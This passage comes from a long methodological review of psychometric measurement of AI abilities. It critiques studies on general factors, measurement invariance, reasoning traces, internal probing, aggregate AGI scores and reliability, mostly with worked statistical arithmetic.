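A single correlation should therefore be compared with −0.25 instead of zero. If the true value were −0.25 for every pair, 95% of correlations from samples of nine models would fall between about −0.81 and 0.55, a range that includes both 0.461 and −0.757. The researchers warn against relying on individual coefficients from nine models and ask readers to focus on the broader pattern of links and trade-offs, but the calculation produces a general pattern of trade-offs by itself.

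Krakauer's analysis has the same problem. After he removed the first component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. The benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it was much like subtracting each model's average score. That subtraction alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, yet he takes the negative correlations as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general factor.

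The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs correlate positively. In Krakauer's data, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. He calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. These groups largely reflect the second component, whose eigenvalue was only 0.35. After he corrected for release dates, parallel analysis did not support keeping a second component. The two groups are a reasonable hypothesis to test on new models, but 19 models and five benchmarks are too few to establish them.

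An evaluator can avoid these forced negative correlations by measuring general strength with a separate set of benchmarks, so that the leftover scores no longer have to add up to zero. The evaluator can also simulate models that differ only in general strength and run their scores through the same analysis to see what correlations it produces. Using more tests also helps, because with twelve the forced average correlation is only −0.09.

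### Why models are a poor sample

The usual calculations of statistical significance assume that the test-takers are independent, but models often aren't. The nine models in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* include Wan2.2 and a version of it that the researchers trained further on their own reasoning tasks. The 53 configurations in GIM include many repeats of the same model, since 35 of the configurations that Patel and colleagues report come from just 11 models. The 53 configurations therefore provide much less information about how abilities vary than 53 unrelated models would.

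Krakauer points out that models from different companies also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores may be correlated because of shared data, without a shared mechanism. Companies also work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. If a company works to improve mathematics and programming at the same time, scores on the two will rise together even if the abilities are separate.

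Progress over time adds to the correlation between ability scores. Suppose spatial and sequential scores are unrelated among models of the same generation, with a standard deviation of 10 points each, and the next generation scores 30 points higher on both. If the sample has equal numbers from each generation, the difference between generations contributes a variance of 15² = 225 to each score, and the differences within a generation contribute 100. The correlation in the whole sample is 225 / 325 = 0.69. An analyst who ignored the generations would find a strong common factor, even though the scores are unrelated within each generation.

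Krakauer tested how much of the general factor comes from progress over time by removing the average trend in scores. Release dates explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so progress over time accounts for some of the general factor but far from all. The correction doesn't adjust for differences in size or training among models released at the same time.

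He also argues that the general factor has weakened since companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and Krakauer accepts that these are too few models to confirm a change. By the later period, scores on several benchmarks were close to the maximum. When all the models score nearly the same on a test, its correlations with other tests tend to fall, whether or not abilities have become more specialised.

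### Room for narrower abilities

A strong general factor does not rule out separate abilities in models, just as it doesn't in people. But the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, Krakauer notes, and typically 65–90% in model scores. That leaves less variance for narrower abilities to explain, and some of what remains is measurement error.

The comparison between people and models may also exaggerate the difference. Samples of models often run from small, early systems to the best ones available, a far wider range of ability than psychologists usually study. If psychologists tested a group that mixed six-year-olds with adults, they too would find a very large general factor, because the adults would do better on nearly everything. Analysing models of similar overall strength would better show how abilities differ among the models a buyer might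 choose between.

None of the studies above gave language models a set of spatial tests like the ones the British twins took. The studies' results make a large general factor very likely in any future study, but they don't show whether the four levels would separate beneath it.

A proper study would need about three tests at each level, with the same formats repeated across levels, such as a written story, a picture and a multiple-choice puzzle. If two spatial tests in different formats still had a true correlation of 0.3 after general strength was removed, detecting it four times out of five would take about 85 independent models. That many models may exist, but it would be hard to find 85 after excluding close relatives and models far too weak to be of interest.

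## Testing whether models solve the items the way people do

A test that records only answers can't distinguish between different ways of solving the same item. For example, a robot starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves three squares east, two squares north and one square west, and the task is to say where it ends up. One person pictures the grid and follows the robot across it. Another calculates that 3 − 1 = 2 without picturing anything. Both answer (2, 2) and get the same mark.

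A model could use either method, or one that no person uses, so an evaluator who labels this question "spatial" may be measuring arithmetic. The risk is greater with models than with people, because the evidence that spatial tests measure a shared ability comes from people. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to a model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

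### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem whenever they move a test from one population to another, for example by translating it. They want measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. If it holds, two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write the relation between score and ability as

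score = α + λ × ability + e

Here α is the expected score at an ability of zero, λ is the loading, and e covers everything else that affects the score. Full invariance requires all three to be the same in both groups.

Suppose that two spatial tests work like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Street described in words | Rotated shapes in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 + 10 × ability | 50 + 10 × ability |
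| Models | 50 + 10 × ability | 30 + 10 × ability |

A person with an ability of 1 should score 60 on both tests. A model with the same ability should score 60 on the first and 40 on the second, perhaps because it has trouble reading pictures. An evaluator who used only the picture test would wrongly conclude that the model had less spatial ability than the person. Evaluators can still use the picture test to compare models with one another because the loadings are equal, a weaker condition called metric invariance. If the models' loading on it were zero, the test would not measure spatial ability in models.

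To test for invariance, researchers give the same tests to a sample from each group and estimate α and λ separately for each group. They usually use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which tests should load on which factor. A statistically significant difference in α or λ between the groups counts against invariance.

Researchers can also check single items for differential item functioning, which *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) defines as a difference in how people from two groups respond to an item even though they have the same underlying ability. Suppose that, among people and models who get 30 of 40 questions right, 80% of the people but only 35% of the models solve a rotation question. Researchers then have to find out why. They should remove the question if the picture is blurred, but probably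 keep it if the models struggle with rotation itself, because rotation is part of what the test is meant to measure.

All this is harder with models than with two groups of people. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a few originals. It is also unclear whether a model should count as one individual or as a population, since different instructions can make it answer in the role of many different characters.

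Researchers also need some items that they already trust to work the same way for people and models. If models do worse than people on every item, the scores alone can't show whether the models have less ability or the whole test puts them at a disadvantage.

Invariance can fail badly on personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a standard human inventory to three language models. The models tended to agree with whatever statement they saw, even when statements had opposite meanings, and this bias reached 1.5 points on the rating scale. Their answers also did not group into the five traits found in people. A common check of internal consistency could still give good results, so an evaluator who used only that check would have missed the problem.

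Ability tests are less vulnerable to this failure, because a rotation problem can't be solved by agreeing with a statement. But even if an ability test passed every invariance check, that would not show that people and models solve it the same way. Invariance concerns how scores relate to ability, and two different procedures can produce the same relation.

### Which items are hard

If models solve problems as people do, the problems that people find hard should be hard for models too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with four exams whose questions had difficulty ratings based on real students. They gave the questions to 21 models, treated the models as a class of students, and estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers.

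| Exam | Correlation between human and model difficulty | Questions that at least 90% of models solved | The same, among the third that people found hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Li and colleagues interpret these low correlations as a fundamental divergence between people and models. On the medical exam, much of the apparent divergence could be a ceiling effect. In their statistical model, a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many of the 21 models solved it. About three-quarters of the medical questions were solved by 19, 20 or all 21 models, so their estimated difficulties are almost tied and could not correlate strongly with anything.

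The Cambridge exam is more informative because fewer of its questions were so easy for the models. Of the third of questions that people found hardest, 22% were solved by at least 90% of the models, while the published figures imply about 42% for the rest of the exam. So questions that are hard for people tend to be harder for models, but the match is loose. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) likewise reports that models preserve the human order of difficulty much better in some subjects and tests than in others.

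A loose match doesn't show which features of a question cause the difference. *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025) examines these features in spatial reasoning. Researchers from Microsoft, the University of Cambridge and other institutions collected 915 questions from spatial aptitude tests for children aged 11 and over. Experts counted the visual components in each question and its answer options. They also counted four kinds of reasoning step: matching patterns, analysing spatial relations, manipulating shapes and making logical deductions.

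The researchers then trained a program to predict whether a particular solver would get a question right, based on these counts and the image's resolution. They did this for three people and 14 models from 2025 or earlier, on 402 of the questions. They conclude that human correctness is "highly predictable", while the models' performance on individual questions is largely random.

The numbers support a much weaker contrast. For the three people, the chance that the program rated a question the person got right above one the person got wrong was 0.58, 0.64 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The weighted F1 scores, a second measure of prediction, were 0.63, 0.82 and 0.80. A program that always predicted "correct" would have scored about 0.60, 0.81 and 0.78, because these people got 72%, 87% and 85% of the questions right.

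For most of the models, the predictions were no better than chance. The open models scored about as well as random guessing, and lucky guesses can't be predicted. A stronger model might get the same questions right every time for reasons that these features miss, since the researchers chose them with human solvers in mind. Asking it each question several times would show whether its answers were random. The answers probably weren't entirely random, because models did better on the questions that more of the three people had solved.

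The conditions also differed, because people saw the question and answer options in one picture, while the analysis of the models used separate pictures. Separating the pictures raised the accuracy of OpenAI's models by about 4% on average.

The researchers also compared effort, measured by response time for people and output length for models. People took longer on questions with more steps of spatial analysis, manipulation or deduction. Models also produced longer output when questions had more reasoning steps, but analysing spatial relations was the least predictive feature, and visual complexity was also associated with output length. The similarity is weak evidence that people and models share a process, because a problem with more steps takes more work under almost any method.

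A more revealing test would vary a feature that matters only to a solver using a particular process. When people imagine an object turning, as in Negen's experiments, their performance changes steadily with the angle. For a solver that calculates new coordinates, 160 degrees should be no harder than 40. An evaluator could show models the same shapes at many angles and see whether accuracy or the amount of reasoning changes steadily with the angle, as human performance does. The kinds of errors can also help. Haznitrama and colleagues found that people's errors mostly came from forgetting their earlier moves, while weaker models often chose boxes that didn't exist.

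### What models write while they reason

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and these texts, called traces, seem to offer a direct view of the process. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, used them for the largest comparison of this kind. From research on human thinking, they drew up a list of 28 elements in four groups:

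- Four are properties that good reasoning should keep throughout, such as logical coherence.
- Five are metacognitive controls, such as choosing a strategy or recognising what one doesn't know.
- Seven are ways to organise information, including by space, time, cause or sequence.
- Twelve are operations, such as checking a step, working backwards from the goal or abstracting from examples.

The collection has 192,709 traces from what the paper counts as 18 models. Sixteen are text models, which produced 169,792 of the traces, and one handles audio. The paper counts a set of 18,000 worked solutions to image problems as the eighteenth. Some of these solutions are based on templates that people wrote and two other models then polished. The solutions are training material, so they don't show how any model reasons by itself. GPT-4.1 marked where each element appeared in the traces.

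For comparison, 18 people solved some of the same problems while thinking aloud, which gave 54 human traces. In one problem, the solver must decide whether dominoes can cover a chessboard missing two opposite corners. One person soon noticed that the missing squares are the same colour while each domino covers one square of each colour, so dominoes can't cover the board. That person's trace was 166 tokens long, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens, much of it listing squares and rechecking their colours.

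The counts show the same pattern. Self-awareness was strongly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the models', and abstraction in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the models'. But this comparison rests on only 30 hand-annotated traces, and human and model traces are not equivalent. People spoke aloud, could search the web and left much unsaid, whereas a model's trace is text that it learned to produce. A person may organise a problem spatially without mentioning it. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that this is why annotators often marked ways of organising information as only partly present in the human traces.

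Their broader conclusion is that models rely on the wrong elements. Logical coherence appears in 91% of traces but has a weak association with success, which they put at 0.091. Spatial organisation appears in only 9.8% but has an association of 0.252. The measure, positive pointwise mutual information, is

log (success rate of traces with the element / success rate of all traces)

with negative values set to zero. An element that appears nearly everywhere can't score high on this measure. If 91% of traces contain it, their success rate can be at most 1 / 0.91 = 1.10 times the overall rate. The maximum is therefore about 0.09 with natural logarithms, or 0.14 with logarithms to base 2. The figure for logical coherence is close to that limit, so it gives no reason to think that models handle coherence badly. The result for self-evaluation is more convincing. It appears in 53.5% of traces, which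 leaves plenty of room for a strong association, and the figure is only 0.031.

An element's association with success also doesn't show that it causes success. To test this, Kargupta and colleagues wrote prompts telling models to follow the sequence of elements most typical of successful traces. The average change in accuracy across problem types ranged from a 52.6% drop for one small model to a 22.5% gain for Qwen3-14B. These averages exclude design problems, on which every model's accuracy fell to zero.

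Some of these changes may come from asking the model the same questions twice. About half of the test problems were ones the model had previously got wrong, which set its starting accuracy near 50%. Even without guidance, a model that normally solves 70% of such problems would tend to move back towards 70% on a second attempt, and one that normally solves 20% would tend to fall. The results are similar, with larger models mostly gaining accuracy and the weakest ones losing it. Asking the same questions again without the guidance would show how much of the change the guidance caused.

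A deeper problem is that a written trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Kargupta and colleagues cite evidence that a model can write a correct chain of reasoning while its internal computation does something else, and that the chain may be an after-the-fact justification. One check is to alter a step in the trace and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same however the step is changed, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Analyzing traces is also hard with many commercial models. Kargupta and colleagues left out Gemini and GPT-4 because those models provide only summaries of their reasoning.

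### What happens inside the model

Researchers can avoid relying on traces by studying a model's internal activity, the numbers that each of its layers passes on to the next. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, did this for three spatial computations:

- Relational tasks give facts such as "B is left of A" and "C is behind B", then ask how two objects are related that no single fact connects.
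- Orientation tasks give a starting direction and a series of turns, then ask which way the solver is facing.
- Program tasks give a starting point such as (0, 0, 0) and a series of moves, reflections and other operations, then ask for the final position.

They tested versions of two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, in English, Chinese and Arabic. Each question had four options, and the model had to answer with a single letter, without writing any reasoning first.

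They began with probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to recover a quantity, such as the robot's position, from the activity in one layer. Its success is usually given as R², the share of the variation in that quantity that it recovers. These are the English results for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| | Relational | Orientation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | 49.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
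| Qwen2.5-7B, best probe R² | 0.37 | about 0 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, correct answers | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, best probe R² | 0.38 | about 0 | 0.39 |

Llama's scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably failed to give its answers in a form the program could score. Yet the probes recovered positions from its activity about as well as from Qwen's. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would have concluded that Llama had no spatial information, which is wrong for two of the three tasks.

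A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, An and colleagues ran the model on pairs of program problems that differed in one operation, such as "move left" instead of "move right". They then used activation patching, which meant copying the activity at one layer from the second run into the first. The model's output shifted towards the answer to the second problem, most strongly when they patched layers 14 to 18. This is good evidence that information in those layers affects the answer. But patching copies everything that differs between the two runs at that layer, so it can't show whether the model has something like a map or just a record of the words and numbers.

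Another experiment used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on the program tasks and by 29% on the orientation tasks. Removing other features had almost no effect.

The orientation result is hard to accept as evidence of a spatial process. Qwen scored at most 28% on those tasks, about what guessing would produce, and the probes found almost no trace of direction. If the 29% drop is a proportion of the original score, accuracy fell from 28% to about 20%, which is below chance. If it means percentage points, the score would have fallen below zero. Since the model didn't appear able to track direction, removing the features can't have taken that ability away, but it may have changed which letter the model preferred when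 it guessed.

An and colleagues also report that only 12–18% of the important features were shared between task types, which suggests that "spatial reasoning" is not a single process in these models. However, they trained separate autoencoders for the different tasks, and these can divide up the same information differently. Even if the mechanisms do differ, scores on the tasks could still be correlated, as scores on rotation and perspective taking are in people.

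The program tasks are like the question about the robot at (0, 0). An and colleagues designed them to isolate spatial computation, but found that many of the errors were purely arithmetic, and they suggest that success partly reflects skill with numbers. This is a warning that a spatial question can easily measure something else. The findings may not apply to larger models or to models that reason in writing first, as most leading ones now do.

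### The dispute over human labels

Sühr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests made for it. They argue that a human test can fail in two ways. Its items may relate to the construct differently in models than in people, which is the problem of invariance. Or the construct may not apply to models, because psychologists derived it from people, who have bodies and social lives. They recommend that evaluators look for the dimensions along which models differ, some of which may have no human counterpart.

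In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable but did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some correlations were negative. This is a serious problem for those tests, but less so for reasoning tests, because a reasoning test requires the model to do the thing being tested, while a questionnaire about sexism asks for an opinion the model may not act on.

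The opposing view defines an ability by what a system can achieve, whatever the mechanism. DeepMind's framework roughly follows this view, and Millière and Rathkopf's example of addition supports a version of it. The philosophical background is functionalism, which Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. Functionalism identifies a mental state by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, rather than by the material that realises it.

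*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, by Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, argues that AI researchers often slip from this view into a cruder one, in which matching outputs are enough. The paper uses the term "ascription fallacy" for the resulting mistake of seeing a system perform like a person and then explaining its performance with the theory that explains the person's. Similarly, we can't learn how a bird flies by studying an aeroplane's engines, even though both fly.

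The paper's test case is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a system trained to match human choices will naturally match them, and that many different mechanisms could produce that match.

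They score Centaur on a task in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward whose chances slowly change. The score has three parts, each from 0 to 1:

| Part | What it covers | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the system has the mechanisms that theories of human learning require | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Generality | How many domains it covers, including movement and the senses | 0.25 | 0.37 |
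| Performance match | Whether its accuracy and errors resemble people's | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The weighted total is 0.42. Centaur meets only one of the four structural requirements, which is to keep information available between the two choices. For instance, it doesn't update its internal values after each reward, as the standard theory says people do.

The grid makes the disagreement explicit but can't settle it. Half of the total score comes from structure, so a system that matched human behaviour perfectly with entirely different mechanisms could score no more than about 0.5. That weighting is reasonable for the framework's stated purpose of explaining human thought, but someone who cares only about achievement would give structure no weight.

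Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's predictions with ordinary language models that had information about the task but no training on human choices. On average, the best one assigned a probability of about 58% to the choices people made, compared with about 60% for Centaur and 50% for guessing. (These are geometric means, calculated from the paper's error scores.) Centaur's training on human choices therefore seems to add little.

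But when the researchers removed the current trial's reward from the material, the same model fell to about 51%. A person making a choice doesn't yet know whether it will be rewarded, so the original result may have depended on information that no participant had. The ascription fallacy is still a fallacy, but this experiment is weak evidence that ordinary models can do what Centaur does.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on human tests can give useful information about what models can do, and that benchmarks are good for ranking models. They object to treating the scores as measurements of human traits. Those who define abilities by achievement don't need the scores to measure human traits, but they do need them to reflect more than performance on the particular items in the test, and naming a test after a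 human ability can't guarantee that.

Tests made for AI would have to meet the same requirement: an invented category such as "state tracking from a written record" still has to predict performance on other tasks that fit the description. The open problems Sühr and colleagues list include choosing meaningful constructs for models and keeping a test valid when models change so fast. For now, the practical option is to borrow human categories as hypotheses and test them on models.

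### When the process has to match

How much any of this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to do with the taxonomy.

| Use | Must models work as people do? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for work just like the test questions | No | Questions that represent the work |
| Checking whether a model reaches human performance on a set of tasks | No | The same tasks under comparable conditions |
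| Predicting how a model will do on new spatial tasks | No | Evidence from models that spatial scores go together |
| Comparing the spatial ability of models and people | Not necessarily | Measurement invariance |
| Using models to estimate how hard questions are for students | Not necessarily | Human and model difficulties that match on similar questions |
| Finding out why a model fails | No | Evidence about the model's own process |
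| Using a model to explain human reasoning | Yes | Matching mechanisms as well as matching answers |

Most uses of the four levels fall in the first three rows. The buyer choosing between Model A and Model B for floor plans needs the model's method to work on the plans it will be given, whether or not the model pictures a room. A model that solves spatial questions by adding coordinates may do very well when the plan gives measurements and badly when it gives only a drawing. The buyer could find this out by testing both kinds of plan, without studying the model's internal activity.

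Evidence about how a model solves items is most useful when testing every relevant case is impractical. For example, a developer who knows that a model relies on coordinates can predict that it will struggle with unlabelled drawings and test those first. The developer doesn't need to know whether people also rely on coordinates to do this.

The correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 in the fifth row are far too low for a company to set the difficulty of a school exam by giving it to models, which requires the same questions to be hard for models and pupils. Adding stronger models would probably make the problem worse, since they would get even more of the questions right.

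## Reporting a profile and checking what it predicts

A buyer who has four ability scores for a model still needs to know whether they are good scores, how precise they are, and whether they help predict performance outside the test.

### Comparing a system with people

A score of 60% on spatial questions may be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. Burnell and colleagues use a three-stage protocol that makes such scores interpretable by comparing them with people's scores.

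In the first stage, the evaluator tests the system on several tasks for each ability. The tasks should isolate the ability and vary in format and in how hard people find them. They should be kept private so that no developer can train a system on them. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, the evaluator gives the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. They get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system. Burnell and colleagues require this education level because many real tasks depend on knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling.

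In the third stage, the evaluator builds the cognitive profile by calculating the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each ability. Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median on any ability as a significant weakness. Most people would not beat the median on all ten of the faculties they list. If the ten were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would do so (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but it must still be well below half.

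Giving people and systems the same tools is difficult because many AI products have tools built in. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product, since developers often don't disclose its parts and testing the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can raise a score greatly, as they did on the rotation puzzles described earlier, so a profile should list which tools the system had.

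### How much a score can vary by chance

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in a profile: poor tasks, tasks that don't isolate the ability, and randomness in the system's answers. The limited number of questions is another, and it is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that an invented Model C answers 50 questions at each of the four levels:

| Level | Correct | Score | 95% confidence interval |
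|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 45 of 50 | 90% | 82% to 98% |
| Spatial | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 74% |
| Sequential | 27 of 50 | 54% | 40% to 68% |
| Conceptual | 40 of 50 | 80% | 69% to 91% |

If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the evaluator could have asked, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For the spatial level, it is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136, or about 14 points either way.

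Converting the score to a percentile can make the uncertainty look larger. If people's scores on these questions are normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a score of 60% is at about the 25th percentile, but the interval from 46% to 74% runs from about the 5th percentile to the 60th. A chart that shows only the 25th percentile hides the possibility that the model is better than the typical person.

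Model C's spatial and sequential scores can't be told apart. Even a model with true success rates of 60% and 55% would usually show no significant difference on a test of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an evaluator needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

questions at each level. The 1.96 sets the usual standard of significance, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance. With 50 questions per level, the gap has to be about 27 points for the same chance of detection.

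Asking the same 50 spatial questions many times averages out randomness in the model's answers but gives no information about other spatial questions. Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because both then face the same hard and easy questions. Suppose one model scores 60% and the other 55%, and only the better model is right on 10% of the questions and only the worse one on 5%. Fewer than 500 questions are then enough to detect the difference.

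A profile also allows many comparisons. Four levels make six pairs, and even if a model were equally good at all four, at least one pair would show a statistically significant difference about one time in five. An evaluator who picks out the largest gap in a finished profile therefore needs a stricter standard than one who predicted that gap.

### Combining the scores

People who commission a profile often want a single number as well. The simplest is the average, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for their AGI score. The average has the smallest sampling error because it uses every question, but it lets strengths make up for any weakness.

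The minimum is the score on the weakest ability alone. Using it makes sense if every task needs every ability, but it leaves out most of the data and tends to be too low. If a model's true success rate were 60% at all four levels, its lowest score on 50 questions per level would average about 53%, so a balanced model would appear to have a weakness.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise that uses a family of averages:

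*M*ₚ = (average of *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* stands for each ability score, and the exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, *M*ₚ is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and *M*ₚ approaches the lowest score as *p* becomes very negative. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean takes its place there. Fourati's coherence score is the average of *M*ₚ as *p* goes from −1 to 1.

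The three rules give these results for Models A and B from the opening example:

| | Level scores | Average | Coherence score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100%, 30%, 70%, 80% | 70% | 63.8% | 30% |
| Model B | 90%, 90%, 20%, 80% | 70% | 59.5% | 20% |

Model A does better than Model B on both the coherence score and the minimum, but only because it answered three of the ten questions correctly at its worst level and Model B answered two at its own. A difference of one question in ten is too small to show that Model A is better.

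Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that the average therefore overstates progress. By the coherence score, GPT-4 gets 7% instead of 27%, and GPT-5 gets 24% instead of 58%. (The average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total given earlier because Fourati used slightly different component scores.)

GPT-5's coherence score of 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and a single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would hardly change the average, but it would raise the coherence score to about 36%. The choice is arbitrary because no ability test can distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1%.

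Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. It would be better evidence if the coherence score ranked many models more accurately than the average does on tasks that need several abilities.

How a buyer should combine the scores depends on how their work combines the abilities. If 80% of a company's questions are spatial and 20% are sequential, a weighted average is appropriate, and it predicts 38% correct answers for Model A and 76% for Model B. But if every job needs one spatial step and one sequential step, and the steps succeed independently, the chances multiply. Model A should then complete 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of jobs and Model B 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. The same profile strongly favours Model B for the first kind of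 work but barely separates the two models for the second, which is a good reason to publish the separate scores even if the report also gives a total.

### Weights and stability

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to treating intelligence as a checklist. On this view, intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are the standard example. Members of a species share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors. In a person, strategies such as redirecting attention can keep reasoning going when working memory is strained.

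Reynolds concludes that evaluators should give more weight to abilities on which others depend. The proposed weights combine each ability's loading on the general factor in people with a judgment about which abilities depend on which. In Reynolds's illustration, reasoning gets 14% of the total weight, processing speed 6%, and long-term memory storage 7%.

The argument for unequal weights is sound, but the weights used to illustrate it undermine it. Reynolds's main complaint about equal weighting is that a system unable to retain anything new can still get a high total. Yet the example gives memory storage less than the 10% it has in the original scheme, and it raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64% when applied to the component scores given earlier. Loadings on the general factor measure how strongly an ability correlates with others in people, not how much its absence would impair a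 machine. Reynolds acknowledges this limitation and suggests replacing the weights once researchers have impaired or improved single abilities in AI systems and measured the effects. Until then, Reynolds recommends also reporting the equally weighted total and showing how the result changes with the weights.

An evaluator should also check whether abilities persist, since a single test session can't distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. Reynolds proposes separate measures for whether a system retains what someone has taught it, whether it corrects its own errors, and whether its profile keeps the same shape when conditions change. To measure the last, the evaluator retests the system, for example after a delay or without its usual tools, and correlates the new ability scores with the old ones. The stability index is (1 + *r*) / 2, where *r* is the average correlation.

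Checking retention is worthwhile for a system that is supposed to learn on the job. The stability index is less useful, because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. If removing a tool halved all four of Model C's scores, the index would still be 1. If a model were equally good at everything, the small differences among its scores would be due to chance and would change at every test, so the index would average about 0.5 even if the model had not changed. Reporting the change in each score, with its margin of error, would avoid both problems.

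### Reliability as part of the profile

A model can also be inconsistent within a single session. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, to measure this on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

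The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly. When every attempt in a family had to succeed, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model that scored 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the five succeeded at least once in every family, so they all scored 100% when one success was enough.

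Much of the drop can be explained without any special kind of unreliability, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The result does show that the failures were spread over many families instead of being concentrated in a few. The practical effect is larger than "97%" suggests, because a process with 20 such steps would finish without an error only 54% of the time.

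Reliability belongs in a profile because it varies by ability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. An evaluator using the four levels could ask each question four times and report two figures per level, the average score and the share of questions the model got right every time. The average is enough for a buyer who has people checking every answer, but a buyer who wants to automate the work needs the second figure.

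The exam's scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it in four attempts, and they also required that a failure look shocking. A random sample of easy questions would probably produce fewer errors. The exam also can't supply a complete profile, because it has only two families on cause and effect and none on analogies, which the conceptual level would need.

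### Rating what each question demands

All the scores so far depend on how hard the questions are. If an evaluator replaces ten easy spatial questions with ten hard ones, Model C's spatial score falls even though the model hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues' demand scales, introduced in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, are meant to solve this problem.

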